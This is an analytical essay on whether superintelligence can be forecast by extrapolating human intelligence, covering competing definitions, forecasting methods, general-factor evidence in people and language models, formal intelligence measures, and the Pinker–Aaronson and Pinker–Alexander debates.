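# Superintelligence as an Extrapolation from Human Intelligence: Forecast or Speculation?

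## What is being extrapolated, and what makes a forecast

Superintelligence is the usual name for a hypothetical AI system that far exceeds the best humans, or large groups of experts, in virtually all cognitive tasks. The common reason for expecting one is an extrapolation from human intelligence. In its simplest form, the argument is that people differ in intelligence and machines are approaching the human level, so machines will pass that level and go far beyond it. Some people find this close to obvious, while others think it stretches a vague idea until it is meaningless. Most of the disagreement is about how strongly the premises support the conclusion.

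By late 2026 people were making plans based on this inference. In early November METR, a research organisation that measures what AI systems can do, estimated that the AI company Anthropic's models had been improving almost twice as fast on certain tests as a year earlier. The Business Times' *The end might be nigh. Here, have some Anthropic shares* (2026), an opinion column, reports that the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, reacted by bringing its dates forward five months and now expects a superhuman AI researcher by 2027. On 22 November Alexandr Wang, Meta's chief AI officer, wrote that "superintelligence is arriving". Common Dreams' *Urgent Calls to Halt AI Race Grow* links his post to a claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, a famous open problem in mathematics. An Anthropic mathematician believed he had found the proof with the company's model Claude, but the claim was still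 unverified. Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026), a law firm's briefing, lists bans on superintelligence among the proposals that await American lawmakers. Yet in September Melanie Mitchell of the Santa Fe Institute had said that today's systems are "nowhere near" matching humans' general capabilities, as CBS News' *Humans are "close to being outsmarted" by superintelligence, AI expert says* reported.

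### What the words mean

The inference passes through "the human level", which is a range rather than a single point. General intelligence is the ability to learn and perform well across a wide range of tasks, including new ones. Whether it forms a single scale, on which a machine could rank above a person, is disputed. Artificial general intelligence, or AGI, is a system about as capable as a typical person on most cognitive tasks. Genewein, Franklin and colleagues (2026) also put AGI at the level of the median human in *From AGI to ASI*, a Google DeepMind report. They expect the first AGI to be superhuman at many tasks, because current models already are.

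The human range on a task runs from an ordinary person's performance to the best person's. In *The Singularity*, the philosopher David Chalmers (2010) labels both ends of this range: "AI" is a system at least as intelligent as an average human, and "AI+" is one more intelligent than the most intelligent human. He calls superintelligence "AI++" and suggests that it should be at least as far beyond the most intelligent human as that human is beyond a mouse.

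Definitions of superintelligence differ mostly in whom the machine has to outperform. In 1965 the statistician I. J. Good described an "ultraintelligent machine" that could "far surpass all the intellectual activities of any man however clever". This compares the machine with each person individually. Designing machines is an intellectual activity, so Good's machine is by definition a better designer of machines than anyone alive, and his argument that it would set off an "intelligence explosion" depends on this point. In his 2014 book *Superintelligence*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom defined superintelligence as any intellect that greatly exceeds human cognitive performance in virtually all domains of interest. That definition is broader, since it leaves open what the intellect consists of, and it gives no figure for "greatly".

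Genewein and colleagues set a much higher standard. Their superintelligence reliably outperforms tens of thousands of well-coordinated experts who work on a single problem for ten years, and it finishes in perhaps a tenth of the time. The experts have only the technology of 2010, because people with unlimited tools could first build a superintelligence and then give it the problem, so no machine would ever count as better than people. They also consider a "human obsolescence" test, which a system passes once adding a large group of humans to it makes virtually no difference. They drop it, partly because readers could wrongly take the name to mean that humans would then be useless, when humans would still have to direct the system towards results that humans value.

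At the low end, the blogger thezvi, in *Quickly, There's No Time*, uses "superintelligence" for a system that can fully automate AI research, or do all digital tasks. Such a system might fall well short of matching ten years' work by an entire scientific field. Two people can therefore expect the same machines in 2027 and still disagree about whether those machines will be superintelligent.

The US government now also uses the term in an unrelated sense. On 29 September 2026 President Trump signed an order directing federal agencies to write "Super Intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence". For now, the new term keeps the old one's statutory definition, as IBTimes UK's *Trump Calls AI "A Very Bad and Inaccurate Name"* (2026) explains, so it covers ordinary software, and its use in a federal document does not indicate a breakthrough. Trump has since said that the regulator of US securities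 markets will make the term mandatory, according to The Straits Times' *Trump says US regulator plans to mandate use of ‘super intelligence’ term* (2026).

Bostrom also distinguishes three forms a superintelligence might take. A speed superintelligence does everything a human mind can do, only much faster. A collective superintelligence consists of many smaller intellects that together far outperform anything that exists now. A quality superintelligence is at least as fast as a human mind and vastly smarter.

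The distinction matters because the evidence for each form is so different. Genewein and colleagues list among the advantages of digital systems that computers can run faster and that engineers can copy a program with its memories and pool what the copies learn. Suppose a program were as good as a human expert in every field. Running at human pace, 200,000 copies of it would put in as many hours in one year as 20,000 experts do in ten. So once the first expert-level program exists, speed and numbers seem to depend on hardware. But this calculation covers only hours of work, and doesn't show whether 200,000 copies of one mind would have the ideas that 20,000 different people have. It also gives no support to quality superintelligence, the form most people picture. Chalmers does not count extra speed as extra intelligence, so on his terms an average mind running a thousand times faster is still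 only AI.

### Four claims in one

The simple inference runs together four claims:

- *Possibility*: a superintelligence could exist.
- *Distance*: it would lie far above humans, and not just a little above.
- *Route*: somebody knows a way of building one that would work.
- *Date*: it will arrive by some stated year.

Some people hold one of these without the others. In 1983 the computer scientist and novelist Vernor Vinge argued that a technological "singularity" was inevitable, while conceding that the technical steps towards it "cannot yet be predicted". He thought this was "not important". In *Making AI Inevitable*, Fisher and Severini (2025) recount this episode and contrast it with Bostrom's more careful position of 2009, which makes the outcome depend on present technological trends continuing and on superintelligence being feasible. Bostrom thought both conditions were likely but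 not guaranteed.

Whether machines can reach human-level intelligence is also a separate question from how far they can surpass it. If engineers copied a human brain in software, neuron by neuron, they would have a machine at the human level, but a more accurate copy would be no more intelligent. To go further, they would need what Chalmers calls an extendible method, meaning a method for building intelligent systems that people can easily improve so that it produces more intelligent ones. Genewein and colleagues point to AIXI, a mathematically defined ideal agent that no computer can run, as an upper limit on what any intelligence could do. This limit bears on how much room there is above human intelligence, but not on when machines might surpass us.

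The most tempting mistake is to treat evidence that something is possible as evidence of when it will happen. The argument from evolution is an example. Evolution produced human intelligence through a mechanical process without foresight, so engineers, who have foresight, should in principle be able to produce intelligence too, and faster. Chalmers thinks this makes at least a prima facie case, though he adds that it does not tell us how anyone will do it. But his premise that if evolution produced intelligence, "then we can produce AI (before long)" includes a claim about timing as well as possibility.

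Chalmers is cautious and allows "before long" to mean within centuries. Other writers on his list expected superintelligence sooner. Good expected an ultraintelligent machine by 2000. Vinge, writing in 1993, expected greater-than-human intelligence between 2005 and 2030, and in 1996 the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky expected a singularity by 2021. All of them could point to the human brain and its evolutionary past, but those facts fit every one of these dates equally well, so they cannot favour any of them. Evidence for a particular year has to come from something that changes over time, such as the price of computing or the quality of algorithms, and it is only as good as the link between that thing and superintelligence.

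A date also needs an event and a probability. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), a report from the research organisation RAND, cites a 2023 survey of AI researchers. The median date in the survey was 2047 for machines that outperform humans at every task, and 2116 for the full automation of labour, which requires businesses to put the machines to work. Rewording a question about the same event could shift the answers by ten to fifteen years.

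The probability attached to a date is just as easily misunderstood. Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues (2025) later added a note to *AI 2027* saying that 2027 had been their single most likely year for AGI, and that their medians (the years by which they thought it as likely as not) were somewhat later. Croxton (2026), in *‘I was seriously wrong’*, reports experts who say that superintelligent AI may arrive "as soon as next year". That date is the early end of a range, so it would be a mistake to read it as the middle.

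### Three ways to reach a conclusion about the future

Trend extrapolation means continuing a measured series beyond the data. Suppose a firm sells a million phones a year and its sales have grown by 40 per cent a year for some time. Its managers can sensibly plan for 1.4 million next year. If they continue the same curve for thirty years, however, they will predict sales of about 24 billion phones a year, or three for every person alive today. The arithmetic is correct, but the curve contains no information about why people were buying phones or when they would have enough of them.

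A trend forecast needs a series that measures the thing in question, or something firmly tied to it. The forecast should extend only a modest distance relative to the length of the record, and there must be some reason to think that whatever drove the growth will continue. The historian Henry Adams met none of these conditions. According to Fisher and Severini, early in the twentieth century he took the rate at which coal output doubled, turned it into a general law of acceleration, and eventually extended the law to thought. He concluded that progress would resemble "a straight line to infinity" by 2025 at the latest, although his data measured coal output rather than thought.

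Modern forecasters have better material but face a similar gap. Genewein and colleagues consider the growth of computing power fairly tractable to forecast, because it has been steady for a decade or longer. They think it is harder to predict how that computing power will turn into capabilities.

Mechanism-based inference predicts an outcome from known causes rather than from a series of past observations. Eclipses are the standard example, and people have predicted them both ways. Babylonian astronomers noticed that eclipses recur after about eighteen years and forecast new ones by continuing the pattern, without a correct idea of the cause. Modern astronomers start from the law of gravity and the measured positions of the Sun, Earth and Moon, and they predict the time of an eclipse to within seconds. Each series of eclipses spaced eighteen years apart ends after twelve centuries or more,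 and astronomers can also work out when a given series will end, which they could not do from the pattern alone.

This kind of inference is sound only if the causes have passed tests on other cases, somebody has measured the starting conditions, and the account omits no major factor. Good's argument names a cause, machines that design better machines, but that cause has not passed such a test. Chalmers identifies the crucial assumption as a "proportionality thesis", that more intelligence always brings proportionately more ability to design intelligent systems, and he allows that it may fail. Until somebody measures that relation, part of the argument's proposed mechanism remains an untested assumption.

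A claim about the future is speculation if neither a tested mechanism nor a relevant series of measurements supports it. "There will be a time machine by 2060" is speculation because there is no record of gradually longer trips through time to extrapolate from, and no tested mechanism to reason from. A detailed description of what a time machine would do, such as novelists have written, does not support the claim.

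Calling a claim speculation describes the support it has at a given time, which can change. It doesn't mean the claim is false or silly. Speculation can also be done well or badly. Chalmers calls his own discussion "necessarily speculative" and lays it out as premises and conclusions, so that an opponent can see what they would have to deny. Grba (2025), in *Insidious Imaginaries*, uses the word a little more widely, for "conceptualizing beyond the factual", and is much more critical of it. He complains that Bostrom describes how a superintelligent program might take over the world without explaining how it would come to exist. That goes too far, because Bostrom's book has a chapter on possible routes, but Grba is right on the narrower point that listing routes doesn't show that one of them works.

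In practice, forecasts usually combine several methods. Kokotajlo and colleagues say that trend extrapolations, wargames and expert feedback, among other things, informed their scenario. Solid trends do not make the wargames more reliable, so the support for each step has to be assessed separately.

Another test of a method is its past results, and predictions of eclipses and superintelligence differ most on this test. Astronomers can check their methods against centuries of eclipses. Sarma and colleagues note that AGI forecasters have no comparable set of predictions with known outcomes to calibrate their methods. A few early predicted dates have passed, including Good's 2000 and Yudkowsky's 2021. Both were wrong, and Yudkowsky had disowned his well before 2021.

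## Whether intelligence is a quantity that can be increased

People who infer superintelligence from human intelligence usually assume that intelligence comes in amounts, so a machine could have more of it than any person. The psychologist Steven Pinker rejects that premise. In September 2026 the blogger Scott Alexander, who co-wrote *AI 2027*, challenged him to a public debate about AI. Pinker (2026) declined in *An Open Letter to Scott Alexander* and gave his arguments there instead.

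Pinker argues that people who fear superintelligence treat intelligence as "a quantity of power". They extrapolate from animals to dull humans, smart humans, AI, and finally a superintelligence that knows everything. He holds that any intelligent system is a mechanism that is good at solving some problems and not others, and is also limited by what observation and experiment have shown.

Alexander replied that common sense is enough. He argues that GPT-6 is more intelligent than GPT-3, an older model in the same OpenAI series, that GPT-9 will be more intelligent than GPT-6, and that at some point the series will pass humans. He writes that his argument needs "nothing more complicated or philosophically dubious than this".

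Alexander's comparison between GPT-3 and GPT-6 answers the claim that "more intelligent" never means anything, because the newer model is better at more or less everything that people use either of them for. But he still needs to argue that such increases lead past humans across the board. The GPT models are successive products of one company, which has refined broadly the same method each time, so it is not very surprising that their abilities have risen together. People have a different pattern of strengths, so a series of models could keep improving by its own standards for a long time and still trail humans at some particular thing.

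Pinker returned to the subject in November with a much longer essay, *Will We All Go Together When We Go?* (2026). Robbins (2026), in *Ayn Rand Scores the Alexander-Pinker Brawl*, a pastiche in the novelist's voice, gives Pinker a point for calling intelligence a mechanism and not an elixir. The contrast is a good one, but it doesn't settle whether intelligence is a quantity, since a car engine is a mechanism and engineers still rate engines in horsepower. The elixir picture is wrong to suggest that somebody could add intelligence to a system directly. Developers of language models add computing power, data and parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model), and then find out which abilities have improved. Alexander's strongest argument is that so many abilities have improved at once, often without anyone specifically trying to train them.

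### Many abilities and no agreed weights

In *The Myth of a Superhuman AI*, published in The Technium in 2017, the technology writer Kevin Kelly argues that intelligence has many dimensions. He describes a mind as a bundle of different kinds of thinking, such as deduction, spatial reasoning and long-term memory, each of which varies along its own scale. If there were only one scale, zoologists should be able to rank animals such as an octopus, a horse and a parrot on it, but Kelly says they have no evidence of any such order. A squirrel can remember for years where it put several thousand acorns, which is far beyond human ability, yet nobody infers that squirrels are smarter than people. He concludes that "smarter than humans" is a meaningless concept.

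Kelly's examples of artificial minds were calculators and search engines. Chatbots are much broader, but his picture still applies to them. The philosopher Susan Schneider calls them "savant" systems because they far exceed humans at some things and fall well short at others. Developers would have to make them less capable in many respects to match a normal person, yet they have struggled with tasks that most adults find trivial, such as counting. Schneider warns that anyone who expects AI to behave just like a human before superintelligence is close could be caught off guard, because AI may never pass through that stage.

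Chilson and Schwitzgebel (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence*, build on Schneider's idea. They define "strange intelligence" as a mixture of superhuman and subhuman abilities that doesn't follow familiar human patterns and can combine real insight with bizarre mistakes, even within one field. They argue against what they call the linear model, which places every intelligent being on a single scale that AI climbs from narrow systems, through the human level, to superintelligence. Forecasts of exponentially growing intelligence rely on this model because they need a single quantity to plot over time.

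Their main argument is that any single score for intelligence depends on which tasks are counted and how they are weighted. Suppose somebody lists every type of cognitive task, decides how much each type matters, tests a system on all of them and combines the results into one number, such as 3.56. Somebody else, with an equally plausible list and equally plausible weights, would get a very different number, and no fact about the system would make either number correct.

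Three invented systems show when this matters. Each is scored out of ten for proving theorems and for planning projects. System A scores 9 and 2, system B 5 and 5, and system C 9 and 9.

| Way of combining the scores | A (9, 2) | B (5, 5) | C (9, 9) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal weights | 5.5 | 5 | 9 |
| 30% proofs, 70% planning | 4.1 | 5 | 9 |
| Lowest score only | 2 | 5 | 9 |

A ranks above B when proofs and planning have equal weights, but below B when proofs carry less than three-sevenths of the weight. Which of the two is more intelligent therefore depends on what the intelligence is for. If proofs have weight $w_1$ and planning has weight $w_2$, C leads B by $4w_1 + 4w_2$, which is positive whatever positive weights anyone picks. Economists and mathematicians call it dominance when one option is better than another in every respect, so that nobody needs to agree on how to trade the respects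 off.

Kelly's "meaningless" is therefore too strong. "Smarter than humans" has a clear meaning for a machine that outperforms people at everything they do, though not for one with a profile like A's. Chilson and Schwitzgebel could accept this, since they object to forcing mixed profiles into a single number. But they also predict that machines will have mixed profiles. They argue that as long as human and machine architectures differ, people will probably keep some strengths that machines lack, so a general superintelligence is much less likely than a very powerful savant.

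Different architectures are a good reason to expect ability profiles of different shapes, but a weaker reason to expect that humans will remain better at something. A system that scores 9 and 6 is lopsided in a way that B is not, yet it beats B at both tasks. The step from "strange" to "never superior overall" needs a further reason why the machine's weakest abilities should stay below ours.

Kelly argues that every design involves trade-offs, so a general-purpose mind can't do each thing as well as a specialised one. In The Technium he compares minds with physical machines, which as a class outrun and outlift us, though no single machine beats an average person at everything that person does. The comparison is fair, and it counts against the assumption that general superiority comes automatically once there are enough specialised machines. But trade-offs restrict a design most when resources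 are fixed. A designer with ten points to divide between two skills has to give up some of one to get more of the other. A designer with thirty points also has to choose, but can put 15 into each skill, more than the first designer could put into either. A human brain runs on about 20 watts and has to fit inside a skull, while a data centre has neither limit. A superintelligence would also have to outperform only people, not every specialised machine, and it could run a chess program to play chess.

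Chilson and Schwitzgebel conclude that we should not judge an AI's overall intelligence by a single failure or success. An image classifier that mistakes a strawberry for a toy poodle makes an error no person would make, which would place it far below us on a single scale of intelligence. If intelligence consists of many abilities, the error shows only that the classifier has a blind spot, as optical illusions show that people do. Language models can now score highly on IQ tests, but by the same reasoning those scores are weak evidence of what else the models can do.

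### What the no-free-lunch theorems rule out

Some critics think mathematics has already ruled out general superiority. The AI researcher François Chollet, in his 2017 essay *The Implausibility of Intelligence Explosion*, denied that general intelligence exists and cited the "no free lunch" theorems in support. David Wolpert and William Macready published the best-known of these in 1997. They proved that all methods of searching a finite set of points for a high value, inspecting one new point at a time, do equally well on average if every possible arrangement of values counts equally. Wolpert had already proved similar results for learning from examples.

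A small case shows why something like this has to be true. Suppose a player sees the first three digits of a four-digit string of 0s and 1s and has to guess the last. Exactly two strings share any given first three digits, one ending in 0 and the other in 1, so any fixed rule for guessing is right for one of the two. Every rule is therefore right for 8 of the 16 possible strings. A player who sees 1, 1, 1 and sensibly guesses 1 does no better across all the strings than a player who always bets against the pattern.

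The result depends entirely on treating all 16 strings as equally likely. If only 0000 and 1111 turn up, the player who continues the pattern is always right and the contrarian is always wrong. The world is much more like this second game. Objects keep falling, winter keeps following autumn, and most words mean today what they meant yesterday. By contrast, almost all possible long strings have no pattern, so an average over all of them is mostly an average over noise that nobody has any reason to predict.

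The theorems rule out a system that beats every other at every logically possible problem. Neither Good nor Bostrom required that, since Good wrote of the intellectual activities of human beings and Bostrom of domains of interest. If the theorems ruled out a machine that outperforms people at real problems, they would also rule out a person who outperforms a coin flip. Given the theorems, both sides still need to say which problems they mean when they call one system better than another.

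### The general factor in people, animals and models

Dominance would be a strange coincidence if abilities varied independently, but among people they are correlated. In 1904 the psychologist Charles Spearman reported that pupils who did well in one school subject tended to do well in others, and psychologists have since found the same pattern in nearly every varied set of mental tests. People with large vocabularies, for example, are on average better at arithmetic and at rotating shapes in their heads. Spearman attributed the correlation to a general factor he called *g*. Statisticians estimate it as the weighted combination of test scores that best captures what the tests have in common, and it typically accounts for a little under half of the variation in scores. As Alexander points out, Pinker himself has defended *g* in humans.

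This evidence has limits that matter a great deal for extrapolation. The *g* factor describes differences between people, but it doesn't identify a part of the brain or a substance that a person could have more of. In 2006 Han van der Maas and colleagues showed that *g* could appear without a single underlying cause if separate abilities help one another develop during childhood. For example, reading improves vocabulary, which makes reading easier.

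An IQ score ranks a person against other people. Test designers set the average at 100 and one standard deviation at 15 points, so a score shows how unusual a person's result is. Someone with an IQ of 140 isn't twice as intelligent as someone with an IQ of 70. On a normal curve, an IQ of 200 would belong to about one person in 75 billion, which is many times the number of people alive. An IQ of 1,000 therefore has no meaning, because the scale is defined by comparison with a population that contains nobody like that.

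*Intelligence Is Not a Quantity*, an essay in the newsletter Notes from the Circus, makes a similar complaint about how people in the AI industry talk about intelligence. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, has written of the value of "linearly increasing intelligence", which makes sense only if equal steps on the scale are equal amounts of intelligence. The forecaster Leopold Aschenbrenner likened GPT-2 to a preschooler, GPT-3 to an elementary school student and GPT-4 to a smart high-school student. Those comparisons may put the models in the right order, but they don't establish how far apart the models are or what comes after the highest school grade.

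Alexander argues that the pattern extends beyond people, mentioning research on rats, primates and birds. Kelly's claim that no evidence supports ranking animals by intelligence is out of date, though the evidence is thinner than Alexander suggests. Reader, Hager and Laland compared primate species by counting how often scientists had reported behaviours such as tool use and innovation, and found that species with high counts for one behaviour tended to have high counts for the others. MacLean and colleagues tested 36 species, but on only two self-control tasks. Neither study gives a way to rank an octopus against a horse. Chilson and Schwitzgebel read the animal literature in nearly the opposite way, as showing that skills correlate poorly. Both readings can be right if a common factor underlies different skills in primates but not in groups of less closely related animals.

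The case is better for AI systems. In *Observational Scaling Laws and the Predictability of Language Model Performance*, Ruan, Maddison and Hashimoto (2024) tabulated language models' scores on several benchmarks (standard sets of test questions) and looked for the single combination of scores that best reproduced the differences between models. Alexander reports that this factor explains about 80 per cent of the variance. That figure describes all the benchmarks together, so his phrase "on any benchmark" overstates it, and an individual benchmark may follow the factor much less closely. Even so, 80 per cent is a good deal more than *g* explains in people.

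*Revealing the Structure of Language Model Capabilities* (Burnell, Hao and colleagues, 2023) analysed 29 models on 27 tasks and concluded that three factors (reasoning, comprehension and basic language modelling) fitted the scores better than one. The number of factors found depends partly on which models and tests are included. A collection that ranges from very small models to very large ones will tend to yield one big factor, because the large models are better at almost everything.

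That is good evidence that developers can raise many abilities together, and it gives Alexander most of what he needs to answer the claim that there is nothing to increase. It is weaker evidence about people, because the table doesn't include any. GPT-3 could recall more facts about more subjects than anybody alive, yet it could fail to work out how many trophies are on a table after someone puts down two and adds another. A human would fall far from the line that Ruan and colleagues drew through the models. As a model improves along that line, it surpasses us at different tasks at different times, and the correlation among models can't show when, or whether, it will surpass us at all of them.

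### A formula for intelligence, and its upper bound

Chilson and Schwitzgebel define intelligence as the capacity to achieve goals in environments through the use of information. Shane Legg, later a co-founder of DeepMind, and Marcus Hutter had started from almost the same idea after collecting some 70 definitions by other people. They differ from the two philosophers in thinking that a principled set of weights exists. In *Universal Intelligence* (2007) they proposed this measure:

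$$\Upsilon(\pi) = \sum_{\mu \in E} 2^{-K(\mu)}\, V_{\mu}^{\pi}$$

- $\pi$ is the agent, meaning a rule that picks each action on the basis of everything that has happened so far.
- $\mu$ is an environment. It answers each action with an observation and a reward.
- $E$ is the set of all environments that a computer program could simulate, with rewards scaled so that the total never exceeds 1.
- $V_{\mu}^{\pi}$ is the total reward that the agent can expect to collect in that environment, a number from 0 to 1.
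- $K(\mu)$ is the Kolmogorov complexity of the environment, which is the length in bits of the shortest program that simulates it on some chosen reference computer.
- $2^{-K(\mu)}$ is the weight that the environment receives. Every additional bit of length halves it.
- $\sum$ means that one adds up the weighted rewards over all the environments in $E$, and $\Upsilon(\pi)$, the total, is the agent's intelligence.

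An agent scores well by earning reward in many environments, and simple environments count for much more than complicated ones. This weighting is how the measure avoids the no-free-lunch result. Patternless environments take long programs to specify, so they get tiny weights, and an agent that is good at exploiting regularities scores higher than one that is not.

The formula can rank the three systems from the table if their scores are divided by ten to serve as rewards. If proving theorems is an environment with a 3-bit program and planning is one with a 5-bit program (real programs would be far longer), their weights are 1/8 and 1/32. A gets 0.9/8 + 0.2/32, or about 0.119. B gets 0.078 and C gets 0.141, so the order is C, A, B.

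Hutter had already described AIXI, the agent that gets the highest possible score. Before each action, AIXI considers every program that could have produced all its observations and rewards so far. It weights each program by its length, as in the formula, and chooses the action with the highest expected future reward across all of them. The scale therefore has a maximum, and critics are wrong to say that nobody has defined a general measure of intelligence.

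Nobody can calculate anyone's place on this scale. Establishing $K(\mu)$ means showing that no shorter program simulates the same environment. Some shorter programs will still be running after a million steps, and Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no general method can determine which of them will eventually stop. AIXI has the same problem each time it chooses an action. Hutter also described a version that could in principle be built, because it considers only programs up to a fixed length and running time. But the computation for each action roughly doubles with every bit of permitted length, so allowing programs of 100 bits multiplies the running time by more than $10^{30}$.

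Approximations might ease the problem that $\Upsilon$ can't be computed, but its dependence on a reference computer is a deeper problem. A program that is short in one programming language can be long in another, and Legg and Hutter's definition doesn't specify which language to use. Suppose that another reference computer makes planning the 3-bit task and theorem-proving the 5-bit one. A's score falls to 0.053, while B's stays at 0.078 and C's at 0.141, so B now ranks above A, though C again ranks first on both computers. In 2015 Jan Leike and Hutter himself proved in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality* that rankings by $\Upsilon$ are entirely relative to the choice of computer, and not only in small examples like this one. The arbitrary weights that Chilson and Schwitzgebel object to therefore remain, because the weights depend on the choice of programming language.

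### Superiority without a single scale

Leike and Hutter also proved in that paper that no agent dominates any other if all computable environments count. Wherever two agents would act differently, some environment rewards what one of them does and punishes the other forever. Even a very stupid agent is the best one for an environment that rewards exactly what it does. So nobody can defend superintelligence as superiority at everything. The claim has to be about the abilities that matter for some purpose, such as doing science, writing software, planning, persuading people or running a company.

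With that restriction, superintelligence requires a system that is better than the best humans, or large groups of them, on "virtually all" relevant dimensions, which doesn't require a single scale of intelligence. Bostrom's wording mostly fits this reading. Chilson and Schwitzgebel quote him as assuming a rough linear order, but in the passage they quote he places the AI of 2014 far below humans "on any reasonable metric", which is close to saying that humans were better on every relevant dimension.

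Alexander rightly says that a cruise ship is bigger than a person, "no qualifications necessary", because it is longer, wider, taller and heavier. His favourite joke works because of such cases. *On the Impossibility of Supersized Machines* (Garfinkel et al., 2017) is a parody which argues that machines can never be larger than humans because size has no single meaning. Some people are tall and thin, others are short and fat, and a snake may be dozens of feet long but only inches high. Today's AI systems are more like the snake, exceeding humans on some dimensions but not others, and the parody doesn't show that they will come to exceed humans on all of them.

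Alexander accepts that AI is currently better than people at many things and worse at others. But he argues that if AI keeps improving, it should eventually become better than humans even at the things it is relatively bad at. He grants that improvement will level off at some point but sees no compelling reason to think this will happen at or just below the human level.

This is a fair reply to someone who is sure that progress will stop at the human level. It is weaker as an argument that machines will reach superintelligence, because each ability might level off at a different height, and superintelligence needs nearly all of them to level off above ours. Suppose there are twenty relevant abilities, and machines have a 95 per cent chance of eventually passing the best humans at each. The chance of passing them at all twenty is only about 36 per cent if the outcomes are independent, but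 95 per cent if the abilities all succeed or fail together. The common factor in benchmark scores gives a reason to think that the abilities are linked, and so that the true figure is nearer 95 per cent. But that factor comes from abilities that researchers already test in language models, and the abilities most likely to stay below the human level are ones that nobody tests well.

A superintelligence must by definition be far ahead of humans, but dominance also leaves open how far ahead it would be. Without a single scale, the gap can only be measured task by task, in whatever units each task allows. Chess has good units, since a player rated 400 points above an opponent can expect to score about ten points in eleven games. Scientific judgement has nothing comparable, so a forecast that machines will be far better at it than any scientist needs to specify what machines would get right that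 scientists get wrong.

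## Whether imagining a greater mind shows a way to build one

Someone could forecast exactly what a superintelligent scientist would get right without giving any reason to expect one, because describing an achievement isn't the same as knowing how to bring it about. Pinker based a critique of superintelligence on this difference in a 2022 debate with Scott Aaronson, a quantum-computing theorist who was about to spend a year at OpenAI thinking about AI safety.

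### Einstein at a thousand times the speed

*Steven Pinker and I debate AI scaling!* (Aaronson, 2022) contains an essay by Pinker, Aaronson's response, and Pinker's reply, on whether larger versions of GPT-3 would lead to AGI. Pinker thought the question was probably ill-conceived. In his view, people defined general intelligence either circularly, as being smarter than humans in every way, or as a mystical power to solve any problem. He defined an intelligent system as one that uses information to reach particular goals in a particular environment, so he expected better and better gadgets but no all-purpose superintelligence. He admitted that GPT-3 had refuted his intuitions about what a very large network could do, but he did not think people's amazement at it was a guide to how it would develop.

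Aaronson had no principled definition of superintelligence and offered an example instead. Suppose a computer simulates Einstein's brain neuron by neuron, a thousand times faster than the original. Starting from the physics of 1904, it would discover special relativity in a few hours and general relativity a few days later. (The real Einstein took about ten years to get from one to the other, and a thousandth of that is just under four days.) After a year, it would have done a thousand years of thinking. If engineers added fast simulations of von Neumann, Ramanujan and Jane Austen, with thousands of copies of each, ordinary humans would have little intellectual work left to do.

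He did not expect anyone to build AI this way. He wanted one case that almost everyone would call superintelligent, so that the remaining question would be about engineering rather than philosophy. He said he didn't know the answer to that question, and that a person could think without contradiction that it would take millennia.

Pinker replied that Einstein was not a genius outside his own subject. In Pinker's view, Einstein had been wrong about quantum physics and naive about world government, and a faster Einstein would only produce such opinions more quickly. He added that nobody was reconstructing Einstein's brain, so AI research wasn't moving towards a faster Einstein. Pinker's most technical objection was that speed is of little use when the number of possibilities grows exponentially, as the number of possible scientific theories must. Because a thousand is roughly $2^{10}$, a program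 that blindly tests every theory up to 100 bits long could, at a thousand times the speed, test every theory up to only about 110 bits long in the same time. Scientists succeed because they look in the right places, which depends on how well they think.

Aaronson called this a "switcheroo". The simulated Einstein already looks in the right places before anyone speeds him up, because he is Einstein. That answers the point about blind search, but it leaves open how much he would achieve in the extra centuries. In the comments, the computer scientist Ernest Davis imagined speeding up a mediocre scientist of 1910 who rejected both relativity and atoms, and expected thousands of mediocre papers. Davis accepted that a sped-up Einstein would have produced his great papers within about a week, but he didn't think anyone could be confident about what would have followed.

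Einstein spent most of his last thirty years on a unified field theory that failed, which gives Davis some support. Aaronson thought it would be radical to claim that a thousand years would add little. That claim doesn't seem very radical for one mind, but it is much harder to believe of thousands of different minds that can criticise one another.

How impressive a faster mind seems also depends a lot on the speedup assumed. Chalmers doesn't count extra speed as extra intelligence, but in *The Singularity: A Reply*, his answer to 26 commentaries on his argument, he imagines a being that does in one second what hundreds of geniuses did in five years on the Manhattan Project. He thinks it would be at least as far beyond us as we are beyond dogs. At Aaronson's thousandfold speed, the same five years would take nearly two days, which is still astonishing but easier to picture as the work of a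 very good laboratory.

### Superman and the nuclear vacuum cleaner

Aaronson posted the second round, *More AI debate between me and Steven Pinker!*, on 21 July. In it, Pinker replied to the blogger Sarah Constantin, who had asked why he would not extrapolate *g* beyond people when he defends it as a measure of differences between them. Pinker compared *g* to the overall score in a pentathlon. Better swimmers may also tend to be better fencers, but the correlation doesn't explain how a body works, and he called extrapolating it to a superathlete "an exercise in fantasy but not a means to develop new technologies".

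Pinker then used Superman as an example. Anybody can define a superpower as flight, X-ray vision and enormous strength, and would recognise Superman on meeting him. Steroids make people stronger and faster, yet nobody thinks a large enough dose would produce Superman. Pinker argued that this is because Superman comes from human imagination, not from an understanding of how anything works. Machines do fly and see through flesh, but each uses its own technology, and the concept of a "superpower" would be useless for understanding them.

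Aaronson noticed that Pinker's objection had changed. In June Pinker had called general intelligence meaningless. Now he accepted that people could recognise a superintelligence, but denied that one could physically exist, any more than a perpetual motion machine could. The comparison is too strong, because a perpetual motion machine contradicts the laws of thermodynamics and Pinker named no law that a superintelligence would contradict.

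Aaronson imagined a nineteenth-century sceptic hearing about a single device for talking to friends, playing music, keeping a calendar and doing difficult sums. The sceptic could reasonably have doubted that one "superpower" would provide all of these, yet the computer does. Pinker's example was the nuclear-powered vacuum cleaner, which people predicted in the 1960s. It is physically possible, but it would be very difficult to make and hardly worth having. He added that engineers had failed to automate driving for longer than he would have predicted, although the task is simple and the rewards are huge. He suggested that "surpassing humans at everything" looks very remote when that difficulty is multiplied by everything people do. Aaronson thought they disagreed mostly about timescale. He considered Pinker's point good advice for engineers at the start of a century's work, but not an argument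 about what they might have at the end.

Neither invention does much to settle the question, because anyone can list imagined machines that were later built and others that never were. This part of the exchange fits well with Fisher and Severini's argument that prominent disputes about the future of AI are best understood as disagreements about the history and future of technological change, more than about the technologies themselves.

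### The critique in premises

Pinker didn't number his steps, but his argument runs roughly as follows:

1. People can imagine more of a human trait than any human has.
2. Imagining it specifies no mechanism that would produce it.
3. A technology needs a mechanism.
4. So the imagined being gives no grounds for predicting a real one.

By July both men accepted the first premise, at least in the sense that they would know a superintelligence if they met one.

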